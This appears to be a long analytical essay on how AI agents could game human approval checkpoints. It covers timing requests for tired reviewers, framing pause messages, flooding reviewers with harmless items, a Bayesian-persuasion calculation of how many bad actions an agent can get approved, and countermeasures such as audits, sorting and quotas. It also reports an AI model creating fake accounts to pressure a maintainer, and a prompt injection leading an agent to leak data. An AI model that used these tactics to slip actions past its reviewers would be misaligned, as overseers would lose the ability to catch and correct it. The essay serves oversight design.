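This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues reported that judges knew no details in advance, but Glöckner suggested that rough clues such as the amount of paperwork might be enough. When he removed this foresight, the drop was much smaller. It also appeared only when he copied features of the original data and analysis, such as leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session.

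The effect may still be real. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting and found a smaller fall, from about 60% to 30%. Legal representation did not explain the fall, and the paper's tests gave little support to Glöckner's account. Two of its four authors had worked on the original study, so confirmation by an independent team would be valuable.

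The parole judges became more likely to refuse, but the hurried drug regulators tended to approve. If a tired reviewer tends to refuse, an agent that wants approval should ask early.

The length of requests could also distort a request log. A reviewer with ten minutes until lunch may answer the short requests and leave the long ones. If the short ones are mostly harmless, her approval rate will rise before lunch even though her judgement hasn't changed. An organisation can avoid this by planting requests that contain errors at random times and having her answer them as they arrive.

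### Proving intent from timestamps

A log of request times cannot show why the agent chose those times. An agent may leave the consequential step until last because it depends on all the others. People also choose bad times for innocent reasons. Health regulators presumably want people to read their drug-safety alerts, but they release some of them on Fridays. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study which found that people shared these alerts 34% less on social media when they came out on a Friday.

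With a record of when each request was ready, the rule-maker can check whether the agent holds consequential requests longer than routine ones and whether it releases them when review is weak. But an agent can control when a request becomes ready, for instance by running an extra test that lasts until five o'clock.

Evidence from outside the log can help show why an agent delayed a request. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, found that companies announced their worst earnings news on Friday evenings. They concluded that only those announcements reflected opportunism by managers, partly because insiders traded in the direction of the news afterwards. Comparable evidence about an agent might be that it looked up the reviewer's calendar just before delaying a request, although it could have been looking for a time when she was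 rested.

The rule-maker could learn more from an experiment that moves the reviewer's shift by four hours and leaves the agent's workload unchanged. If the consequential requests move with her tired hours, her tiredness is probably affecting their timing, much as the timing of surges in drug approvals varies with each country's own holidays. If the requests don't move, the result is less conclusive, because an agent that learned in training to ask at five might keep doing so whatever her shift.

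An agent needs the same knowledge of a reviewer's day whether it waits for her to be attentive or inattentive. In the example above, an agent that used this knowledge to get careful review would send its consequential requests in the first half of the day, when the catch rate is 80%. An agent that used it to avoid scrutiny would send them in the second half, when the rate is 50%. An agent without this knowledge would face an average rate of 65%.

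If q is the probability that the agent uses knowledge of the reviewer's schedule well, sharing the schedule gives an expected catch rate of 80q + 50(1 − q) per cent. This exceeds the 65 per cent expected when the schedule is hidden only if q is above one half. A rule-maker who trusts the agent less than that would do better to hide the schedule, but an agent can learn a good deal about it from how quickly the reviewer replies. Fixing or randomising the times of review would stop the agent from choosing them, even if it knew her schedule perfectly.

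## Wording a pause so that approval follows

When an agent stops for approval, it usually writes the message that tells the reviewer what it wants to do. The reviewer has no time to repeat the agent's work, so she judges the action largely by that message. The agent can therefore influence her answer by framing the request, choosing which facts, options and words she sees.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers build agents to present their work on the system's terms rather than the overseer's. Reviewers also tend to accept the account they get. Mitchell and colleagues cite research where experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and other work where people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

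### What an agent can choose without lying

In the earlier example, an agent wants to shut down a hospital's old appointment system. If the system holds 40,000 appointments and 320 of them failed to copy, the agent could report that 99.2% of appointments copied successfully, or that 320 patients have no appointment in the new system. Both statements are true, but the second is more likely to make the reviewer ask about those patients.

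The agent's choice of tests also affects which facts it can report. It might test that the new system opens and prints each clinic's list for the day, but never compare the two systems' appointments patient by patient. It would then not know about any missing appointments, so requiring it to disclose every known problem would not reveal them.

The agent can also gain by controlling which options it offers, as with the take-it-or-leave-it packages described earlier. It might ask the reviewer whether to shut down the old system tonight or on Friday. She can reply that she would rather keep it for another month, but she has to think of that herself. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach. Without that distinction, the agent could treat "not tonight" as agreement to Friday.

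An agent can also word its request so that one answer seems expected. "Ready to complete the planned shutdown" suggests that the hospital has already decided and that a refusal would disrupt the plan. "The old system will stay on unless you approve" suggests that shutting it down is what needs a reason. Both versions may leave the system on until the reviewer answers, but she may feel she needs a better reason to refuse the first.

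Finally, the agent can make delay sound expensive. It might truthfully write that each extra day costs £900 in licence fees but omit that the supplier allows a free week or that telephoning 320 patients would cost more.

None of these choices is improper in itself. A reviewer needs to know the consequences of a delay, and a short list of options saves her time. Under the earlier definition, the agent is gaming the rule only if it worded the request that way partly because doing so would weaken the review.

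Even an agent with no such motive can make a misleading request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only if she knows what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

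### The prosecutor and the judge

A reviewer can't protect herself just by remembering that the agent wants approval, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows. The paper examines how much a speaker can gain by choosing what a listener learns, when the listener reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the speaker is trying to do.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. If she learns nothing about a case, she acquits, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If she learns the truth about every case, she convicts 30% of defendants.

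The prosecutor can do better than either by choosing how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. He has to report the result honestly. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that a defendant with this result has a 30/60, or 50%, chance of being guilty. That is just enough to convict, because in the model she convicts when the two verdicts are equally good. The other 40 defendants are all innocent, and she acquits them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

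The judge reasons correctly. Her beliefs have to average out to the true rate of guilt, and they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor gains by making her certain of innocence in the cases he loses, and only as confident of guilt as she needs to be to convict in the cases he wins. She gets 70 verdicts out of 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

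American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the defendant. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their prosecutor obeys this rule, because his advantage comes from deciding what to investigate. The agent that never compares the two appointment systems would also obey such a rule, because it gains its advantage in the same way.

### A reviewer who approves at 95% confidence

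The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose that a share p of the agent's actions are acceptable, and that the reviewer approves an action when she is at least t confident that it is acceptable. The agent gives a favourable report on every acceptable action and on a share q of the bad ones. After a favourable report, the probability that the action is acceptable is

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)q].

The agent wants q to be as large as possible without this probability falling below t. Setting the two equal gives

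q = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − t)/t].

If 90% of actions are acceptable and the reviewer approves an action when she is at least 95% confident that it is acceptable, the agent can get a share q = 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 47%, of the bad actions approved. Out of 100 actions, she approves all 90 acceptable ones and nearly 5 of the 10 bad ones. Instead of choosing at random which faults to hide, the agent could get the same result by relying on a test that all the acceptable actions and about half of the bad ones pass.

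Her catch rate is only 53%, even though she reads every report carefully and understands why the agent wrote it. A pacing rule that doubled her reading time wouldn't change that, because the reports don't contain what she needs to know. Extra time would help only if she could use it to get information from outside the reports.

Suppose the reviewer gains 1 point from approving an acceptable action, loses 19 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 for refusing. These values make 95% the right threshold for approval. With full disclosure, she would gain 90 points from 100 actions. Under the agent's policy, she gains 90 from the acceptable actions and loses 90 from the bad ones, so she does no better than if she had refused everything.

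The result is sensitive to both p and t.

| Acceptable actions (p) | Confidence she requires (t) | Bad actions approved (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 95% | 47% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% |

The fourth and fifth rows show how urgency helps the agent. If the reviewer believes she will lose half a point from the delay if she refuses, she should approve at 92.5% confidence. If she believes she will lose a full point, she should approve at 90%, and the agent can then get every bad action through without telling her anything. Exaggerating a deadline can therefore help the agent as much as hiding a fault.

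Flooding the reviewer with harmless requests helps the agent in a similar way. If the agent adds 100 harmless requests to 100 that include ten bad ones, and the reviewer can't tell them apart, the share of acceptable requests rises from 90% to 95%. She can then approve everything without lowering her standard.

Raising the reviewer's threshold from 95% to 99% cuts the share of bad actions approved from 47% to 9% without blocking any acceptable ones, because the agent has to disclose more faults to keep its other approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that, in the extreme case where the listener commits in advance to taking the speaker's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains, the speaker has to reveal everything. But an agent can rarely remove all doubt about an action such as a database migration, so a reviewer who held to that standard would stop most of its work.

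### Testing the assumptions

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation, but a real reviewer rarely knows how an agent decides what to report, so the 47% could be too low. If the reviewer assumes that an action has no problems when the report mentions none, the agent can report favourably on all ten bad actions and she will approve them all. If she instead suspects that the agent left problems out, she may refuse acceptable actions from an agent that had none to report.

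The agent may not know enough about the reviewer, either. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not what share are guilty. If earlier prosecutors persuaded the court as effectively as possible, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so the guilty share would be 20%. If the court learned the truth each time, the guilty share would be 40%.

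An agent that sees only its approval rate faces the same difficulty. A rate of 94.7% could mean that 90% of actions are acceptable and earlier agents hid faults skilfully, or that 94.7% are acceptable and nobody hid anything. If the agent wrongly assumed that nobody hid anything, it would calculate from the formula that it should hide about 95% of faults. A favourable report would then mean only a 90% chance that the action was acceptable, and a reviewer who knew this would approve nothing. Uncertainty about the reviewer gives the agent some reason to be more open.

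The model also requires the agent to stick to its reporting policy. An agent that knows an action is bad would still rather report favourably on it. If it always did so, its reports would carry no information, and a reviewer who needed 95% confidence would refuse everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker can conceal evidence without changing the result, provided the listener knows what the speaker investigated and can verify whatever the speaker reports. They also show that a speaker who cannot commit to a policy never gains more than one who can. So 47% is an upper limit when the reviewer understands the situation.

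Because a trained agent's weights stay fixed between updates, it will probably word similar requests in similar ways, which is close to a commitment. Like the earlier models trained on human approval, it could learn to leave certain faults out of those requests without planning to.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a speaker who is only partly committed. In one example, a central bank's report sometimes follows the official method and sometimes carries whatever message a political leader prefers, and a firm reading it can't tell which. Suppose, similarly, that an agent follows its stated reporting policy with probability x and otherwise always reports favourably. The share of bad actions with favourable reports is then

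xq + (1 − x).

As long as x is at least 53%, the agent can state a stricter policy and still get 47% of bad actions approved overall. Below 53%, its favourable reports would be too unreliable even under a policy of admitting every fault, so a reviewer who understood this would refuse every request. Imperfect commitment therefore protects the reviewer only when it is bad enough to stop the work altogether.

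The last important assumption is that the reviewer has no other source of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a judge who sees a result pointing to guilt is exactly undecided between the two verdicts, so even a little extra evidence would help her. Suppose the reviewer has an independent check that flags half of all bad actions and never flags an acceptable one. If the agent doesn't know about the check, the reviewer approves 24% of bad actions instead of 47%.

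If the agent does know, it can report favourably on 95% of bad actions. The check flags half of those, and 47% still get through. The reviewer relies on the check as well as the report, so the agent can make its report less informative without losing approval. Only a check that catches more than 53% of bad actions stops the agent from compensating in this way. A check that catches 90% lets at most 10% through. A rule-maker therefore gains more from a mediocre check if the agent can't predict it, and should not assume that a second source will always help.

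The second source also has to be independent of the agent. During testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, though no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

How much an agent discloses also depends on what it gains from approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who can commission a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if his preferences are close enough to the politician's, and with no study if they are far enough apart. An agent that loses ten points for each bad action that gets through, as in the earlier scoring example, would likewise do best to report every fault. But closer preferences can also reduce disclosure, because the listener then needs less persuading.

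### Evidence from coding agents

Nobody seems to have measured how much an agent's wording affects what human reviewers approve. The closest test used the automatic reviewer that Anthropic built to replace Claude Code's permission prompts, which reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. The developers withheld the agent's own messages from the reviewer so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. They also withheld the results of earlier commands, because these can contain hostile instructions from outside.

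When Anthropic put the agent's own account and the command results back into the transcript, the automatic reviewer did worse on a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the decision. The test can't separate these two explanations, because it added the account and the results together. The set contained only 52 actions, and Anthropic does not report how much worse the reviewer did. The result makes it plausible that an agent's own account can weaken review, but does not show by how much or whether people respond the same way.

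A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested, because it lacked the user's messages. Anthropic therefore kept those messages in. The final version still misses 17% of the 52 dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Hiding the agent's words from the reviewer removes one source of bad arguments for approval, but the reviewer can still produce bad arguments itself.

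The evidence is better on how often agents frame a decision for someone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified the reasons Claude Code stopped in 500,000 completed turns of interactive use.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
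| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Offering a choice was about three times as common as asking for approval. A rule-maker who examined only formal approvals would miss most of the times the agent chose what the user would consider. If a user picks "approach B" from a list and the choice is logged as consent to everything B involves, the agent has obtained approval without describing any particular action.

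The figures don't show that Claude Code slanted its lists, and offering a choice may have been the most helpful thing to do. Claude itself did the classification, and privacy limits kept people from fully checking it. Anthropic also warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. In a separate sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). So people sometimes notice that the agent has left something out, but a count of interruptions can't include the times when they didn't notice.

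### If every summary frames

One objection is that every request involves framing. A summary of the hospital's 40,000 appointments has to leave out nearly all of them, and even a complete log lists events in some order. A rule against framing would forbid summaries, and reviewers can't work without them.

That is a good reason not to require neutral wording, and nobody could enforce such a requirement anyway. But some requests still lead to worse decisions than others about the same action, and a rule-maker can measure this. She could take a set of actions for which the right decision is known, show some reviewers the agent's own requests and others a plain account of the same actions, and compare how often each group catches the actions that should be rejected. If reviewers consistently catch fewer with the agent's wording, she has reason to limit how much of the wording the agent controls,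 whether or not it intended the effect.

In a related experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. The volunteers saw one of four displays. The most elaborate was a structured form that quoted the user's original restriction, named the exact action, stated its combined effect with earlier steps and linked that statement to the recorded events. The form contained the same facts as the full log.

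| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts in a structured form | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the structured form over the log is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in real work than in the experiment. The experiment varied what people saw but didn't test an agent that was trying to persuade them.

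A fixed form has one advantage that this experiment doesn't measure. An agent that writes freely can omit the missing appointments without saying anything false. A form can require it to state whether every appointment copied and how it checked, so it has to report the problem, admit that it didn't check, or lie. The rule-maker can compare its account of the check with the log. The form thus turns some omissions into breaches, which are easier to detect and punish.

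The agent still fills in the answers, and nobody can write a question for every possible fault. Reviewers may also stop reading a form that always looks the same. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic warns against mandating specific patterns of interaction and argues that approval of every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its warning about mandated patterns is reasonable, because a form designed for database changes would suit medical appointments badly.

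Putting raw records beside the agent's summary lets a suspicious reviewer check the summary. In the experiment, the full log was associated with far fewer unsafe approvals than the short description, but people took more than twice as long to decide. The tasks had at most 12 steps, and a day's log from an agent that takes 400 actions would be much harder to search. A reviewer who reads the summary first may also look in the log only for what the summary mentions. Even if she sees an action she should refuse, she may approve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that appeared in prompts, depending on the permission system.

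A second summary by an independent party saves her from searching the log herself. Its author should work from the records and the user's instructions without seeing the agent's account, for the reason Anthropic's test suggests. The author could be another person, which uses up review capacity, or a program. Hossain and colleagues built a program that tracks where each file's contents came from. The program detected 89.2% of 120 staged violations, above the 53% needed in the earlier example to limit an agent that anticipates the check. It caught 86.2% of violations that built up over several steps, but only 63.8% when part of the record was missing. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and that nobody has yet tested whether people using their form would notice one.

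For most requests, the simplest sensible arrangement seems to be a short form in which software fills in the action and its recorded effects, with the log within easy reach. An independent summary is worth the extra work mainly for consequential actions. The agent with 400 actions a day would need four such summaries. It should still be free to add its own explanation, since it may know something that the form doesn't cover and the second author didn't think to ask about. The reviewer could read that explanation last, after forming a view from the other material.

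## Rules that leave the agent fewer choices

An agent can flood reviewers, or batch, time or frame its requests, only because the rule lets it decide what to send, how to group it, when to ask and what to write. A rule-maker can give some of those decisions to someone else. Each rule that does this has a drawback and relies on an assumption that the agent may be able to make false.

### Sorting by someone other than the agent

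Under independent sorting, a person or program other than the agent decides which actions need review and which belong together. For the agent with 400 actions a day, the sorter would put each of the four consequential actions in its own request, so the agent could not hide them among the other 396. Flooding the reviewer would also be harder, since most harmless actions would run without her review. The agent could still choose when to ask for review and how to describe an action.

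Sorting safe actions from dangerous ones is difficult. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the 125 actions from the simulation described earlier in each role. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Real people might agree more or less than this, but any sorter needs a cutoff, and sensible people will disagree about where to put it. Turan's automatic sorter could send every dangerous action to a person only by sending nearly every safe one too. Turan picked the actions to be hard, so a sorter would probably do better on an ordinary day's work.

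A cautious sorter leaves the reviewer open to flooding because it passes on many harmless actions. In the same simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the sorter sent 88% of the harmless actions to a reviewer who could handle 25 actions before tiring, an attack with 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the sorter sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but succeeded about 80% of the time with 250. With better sorting, an agent needs more harmless actions to flood the reviewer, so the rule-maker still has to limit the total.

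Sorting also works only if the sorter can tell what an action would do. A command to run a setup script looks routine if the sorter reads only the command. A sorter that runs the script on a copy of the system and lists the changed files is harder to mislead, though slower and more expensive. The rule-maker should also keep the agent from learning which actions the sorter lets through, or training may favour dangerous actions that resemble them.

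### Order, time and silence

The rule-maker can stop an agent from choosing a bad moment by pooling requests and having software decide when the reviewer sees each one. For the earlier reviewer who tires during the day, a random draw would bring the catch rate back to its 65% average, and keeping all consequential requests for the morning would raise it to 80%. The agent would gain nothing by running one more test to delay a request until five o'clock, because the request would wait until the next morning.

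The main drawback is the wait. A consequential request that is ready just after the morning session waits most of a day, which is tolerable for a database migration but not for a repair to a failing website. The software also has to order requests by their dependencies, so that reviewers see a backup before the deletion that should follow it.

Under fixed hours, an agent can still ask for approval so late that refusing would mean undoing a lot of work. To prevent this, the rule-maker has to set the decision points before work begins. In the hospital example, the clinics would enter their two weeks of bookings only after the reviewer had decided that the new appointment system was fit to use. Someone therefore has to foresee when the work will become hard to reverse.

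Treating silence as refusal, as discussed earlier, removes the benefit of asking when nobody is there. It can also make flooding unprofitable if the reviewer is willing to leave requests unanswered. Suppose an agent sends 1,200 items, and she picks 40 at random, checks them properly and lets the rest lapse. With a catch rate of 86.5% for a six-minute check, a bad action gets through only if she picks it and misses the fault, which happens with probability

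(40/1,200) × 0.135 ≈ 0.45%.

The illustrative curve suggests that the bad action would have got through 94% of the time if she had hurried through all 1,200. But refusal by default also blocks nearly all of the agent's legitimate work, so a manager will press her to answer more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and choosing overseers who do not themselves benefit from approval. Refusal by default needs measures like these to survive in practice, and it also assumes that stopping is safe.

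### Limits on consequence instead of count

A cap on requests fails because the agent can make each request bigger. The rule-maker could instead limit how much possible harm the agent may submit for each minute of review. Suppose the limit is £1,000 per minute, and a routine action could do £100 of harm and a consequential one £30,000. Each routine action then needs six seconds of review and each consequential one needs half an hour. The day's 400 actions take about 160 minutes to review, well within the reviewer's 240.

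Regrouping actions doesn't help the agent under this rule. If it groups a consequential action with nine routine ones, the group could cause £30,900 of harm and needs about 31 minutes. If it splits the consequential action into ten steps of £3,000 each, the steps still need half an hour in total.

However, possible harm does not always add up so neatly. In the earlier example of a payment system, an agent gained control through four requests that each looked modest. The rule-maker can handle this by pricing the agent's whole position instead of the latest step. Let H(k) be the harm the agent could do with everything it has after step k. The charge for that step is then H(k) − H(k − 1), and the charges over n steps add up to

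H(n) − H(0).

The total is the same however the agent divides the work. Reading payment records might add almost nothing to it, while the request to raise the refund limit would add most of it, because that step makes the earlier permissions dangerous. If several agents use the same system, a single limit on the total has to cover all of them.

The scheme depends on estimates of harm, which are partly guesses. Turan scored a needless request at 1, a missed action that needed approval at 5, and a missed action that should have been blocked at 50, and warned that a less extreme ratio would change which policy looked best. The agent must not supply the estimates itself. Each item must also count a minimum amount toward the agent's limit, since otherwise the agent could exhaust the reviewer with thousands of requests that have no possible harm. The rule doesn't restrict when the agent sends requests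 or how it frames them.

### Random audits

Sorting and consequence limits both require somebody to recognise a consequential action. Random audits do not. Suppose the reviewer draws 40 of the day's 400 actions at random and checks each for six minutes, again with a catch rate of 86.5%. Her chance of catching any one bad action is

(40/400) × 0.865 = 8.65%.

If the agent takes n bad actions on different days, the chance that she catches at least one is

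1 − (1 − 0.0865)ⁿ.

An agent that games the rule every week has a 90% chance of being found out within 26 weeks, but one that does a single terrible thing has a 91% chance of getting it past her.

Audits can discourage repeated gaming if the penalty for being caught is large enough. When an agent gains g from each bad action that succeeds and loses P from each one caught, and the reviewer catches 8.65% of them, bad actions benefit the agent on average only if 0.9135g exceeds 0.0865P. The penalty therefore has to be about 10.6 times the gain. During training, this works even on an agent that doesn't know it is being audited, because habits that lose reward on average become less common. It has no such effect on an irreversible action that the agent takes only once, after training.

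Running copies of the same agent improves the odds of detection somewhat. If 26 copies each take one bad action on different days, the audits will probably catch one, and the developer can then withdraw them all. But the discovery may come too late if the copies all act on the same afternoon.

On the illustrative curve, the reviewer would catch 18% of bad actions by spending 36 seconds on each of the 400 actions, about twice as many as she would catch by auditing. Auditing does better only if a 36-second look catches fewer than 8.65% of bad actions. That is possible, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 5% of planted dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. A six-minute audit also gives her time to compare the agent's summary with the log, which offers some protection against framing.

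The agent can weaken audits by adding harmless actions. If it takes 800 actions a day and the reviewer still samples 40, her chance of catching any given bad action falls to 4.3%, and she has a 90% chance of catching at least one only if the agent takes 53 or more. She also has to draw the sample after the agent can no longer change its actions. If the agent knows which actions she has selected and can still withdraw or rewrite them, it needs to behave well only on those 40.

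Even after five days and 200 audits without a bad action, the rule-maker can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.7% of actions are bad, which still allows nearly seven a day. Combining audits with sorting makes sense. The reviewer could check the four actions that the sorter marks as consequential and draw her other 36 audits from the remaining 396 actions. She would then have an 86.5% chance of catching a bad action that the sorter marked and a 7.9% chance of catching one that it overlooked.

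### Planted errors and other measures of attention

Planted errors let the rule-maker detect that review has weakened, whatever the cause, but they do not block any form of gaming. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. They would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't.

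Two planted errors a day would take 12 of the reviewer's 240 minutes if she spent six minutes on each. After 20 working days, the organisation would have 40 results. If her true catch rate were 80%, the measured rate would usually fall within about 12 percentage points of it, so a month of tests would reveal a large drop in her attention but not a slight one. The organisation also has to count how often she refuses sound requests, because a reviewer who refused everything would pass every test.

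The tests work only if nobody can tell them from real requests. If staff write the planted errors and the agent writes everything else, the reviewer may learn to recognise the agent's style and relax whenever she sees it. Her test results would then look excellent while she approved bad requests from the agent. An agent that could recognise the tests might deliberately make its real requests look different.

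Other measures of attention are easier to game because they have no right answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviews get shorter, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who knows about the tracking can leave a request open while doing something else, refuse one at random, or open the log without reading it. An agent could influence the same measures by padding a request so that it takes longer to read, or by including an obvious mistake for the reviewer to refuse. The agent gains from this if the rule lets it work faster while reviewers seem attentive.

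Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire, such as by becoming more confident or easier to skim. That could reveal an agent that adapts to weak review. But they suggest that an agent might monitor the user's behaviour to decide how to engage with them, which would give an untrustworthy agent the information it needs to act when review is weak.

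### Quotas and rankings

Economists have studied a more ambitious kind of rule, which leaves the agent a choice but removes its reason to abuse the choice. A grading curve is a familiar example. A lenient teacher who may give only five A grades can't give one to everybody, so she has to decide which students deserve them most.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) gives a general version. In one example, two people repeatedly choose between two options, and each cares strongly about some decisions and weakly about others. If they made each decision separately, both would always claim to care strongly. The solution is to fix in advance how often each person may make each claim, matching how often it should be true. Someone who uses a strong claim on a minor decision then has one fewer for a decision that matters more to them.

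They prove that as the number of decisions grows, people are truthful in almost all of them and the outcomes approach the ones the designer wanted. The result has exact conditions:

- The decisions are independent copies of one problem, with a finite set of options and possible preferences.
- Each person's preferences are independent of everybody else's and come from a distribution that the designer knows.
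- Each person knows their own preferences, and these do not depend on what others know.
- A person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the separate decisions.
- The designer's target is efficient beforehand, meaning that no other decision rule would make somebody better off on average without making somebody else worse off.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the 2007 paper's definition of truthfulness by loosening a bound, and the theorem still holds.

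The third condition is a problem for pacing because the reviewer's interest in an action depends on facts that the agent knows and she does not. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists in such cases, but other equilibria may be far from truthful.

A quota causes a further problem when consequential actions are rare. The theorem allows a share of forced errors on the order of 1/√K for K decisions, because the number of actual cases doesn't always match the quota. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, each with a 1% chance of being consequential, and must label exactly four. An honest agent would leave an average of 0.78 consequential actions a day unlabelled, which is only 0.2% of all its actions but about a fifth of the consequential ones. A quota of eight would leave less than 1% of the consequential actions unlabelled and add 24 minutes of review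 a day, so a rule-maker should set the quota well above the average number of consequential actions.

*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) gives a more general upper bound on such errors. If a doctor must follow a quota in prescribing three drugs to 200 patients, on average at most 10% will get the wrong drug. The doctor may have to misreport several patients to meet the quota, because moving one from the first drug to the second can push another from the second to the third.

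Having the agent rank cases requires less agreement about how much each one matters. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) considers a principal who knows how likely different cases are but not what the agent wants. The agent ranks the cases, and the principal applies a fixed list of treatments in that order. Under certain conditions, agents with different biases rank honestly, as if they shared the principal's aims.

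For a pacing rule, let θ be how dangerous an action is and let a be the amount of review it gets. The agent ranks its 400 actions by danger, and the top four each get a full check. The condition on preferences is that for any a₂ > a₁ and θ₂ > θ₁,

U(a₂, θ₂) − U(a₁, θ₂) ≥ U(a₂, θ₁) − U(a₁, θ₁).

Frankel shows that having the agent rank the cases gives the rule-maker the best guaranteed result under certain conditions. Extra review must be worth at least as much on a more dangerous action as on a less dangerous one, for both the rule-maker and the agent. The agent must see all the cases before it ranks them and must be unable to opt out. Payoffs must add up across cases, and the agent's possible preferences must include certain extreme ones. The rule uses no payments and no information about the cases beyond the agent's reports.

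An agent that merely dislikes review can satisfy the condition. If it loses one point for every full check, no matter which action the reviewer checks, it gains nothing by misranking the actions. If it also cares a little about avoiding harm, it prefers to rank them honestly.

Quotas are harder to use with agents because an agent usually discovers its next action only after finishing the last. In one of Frankel's examples, the two sides would agree on how to rank any set of known cases, but they disagree about a middling case when the next one is still unknown, because one side expects the next case to matter more and the other expects it to matter less. A quota can still work when decisions come one at a time, but it requires stronger agreement about how to rank uncertain cases, and it achieves less. In another of his examples, with three decisions, ranking them together captures 50% of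 the possible benefit, while a quota for decisions taken in turn captures 30.5%.

Quotas can also reduce framing. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) study a decision-maker who doesn't know what an expert wants or what evidence the expert could provide. Her best protection against the worst case is to fix in advance how often she will make each decision. In the earlier persuasion example, 90 of 100 actions were acceptable and the agent got nearly half of the bad ones approved. If the reviewer commits to approving exactly 90, the agent gets 90 approvals whatever it reports. An agent that cares at all about the reviewer's interests then does best by revealing which ten are bad, which raises her total from 0 points to 90.

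A fixed number of refusals forces her to make mistakes when the number of bad actions varies from day to day. On a day with 13 bad actions, she would have to approve three of them and lose 57 points. On a day with seven, she would have to refuse three good ones.

### An agent that wants to hide the worst item

All these results require some agreement about which cases should come first. Suppose an agent must give one of two actions a full check and the other a glance. A full check catches a bad action 90% of the time, and a glance catches one 20% of the time. One action is sound, and its approval is worth 1 point to the agent. The other is the most harmful of the day, and its approval is worth 10 points to the agent.

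| | Agent's points from the harmful action | Agent's points from the sound action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking (full check on the harmful action) | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False ranking (full check on the sound action) | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 1 | 9 |

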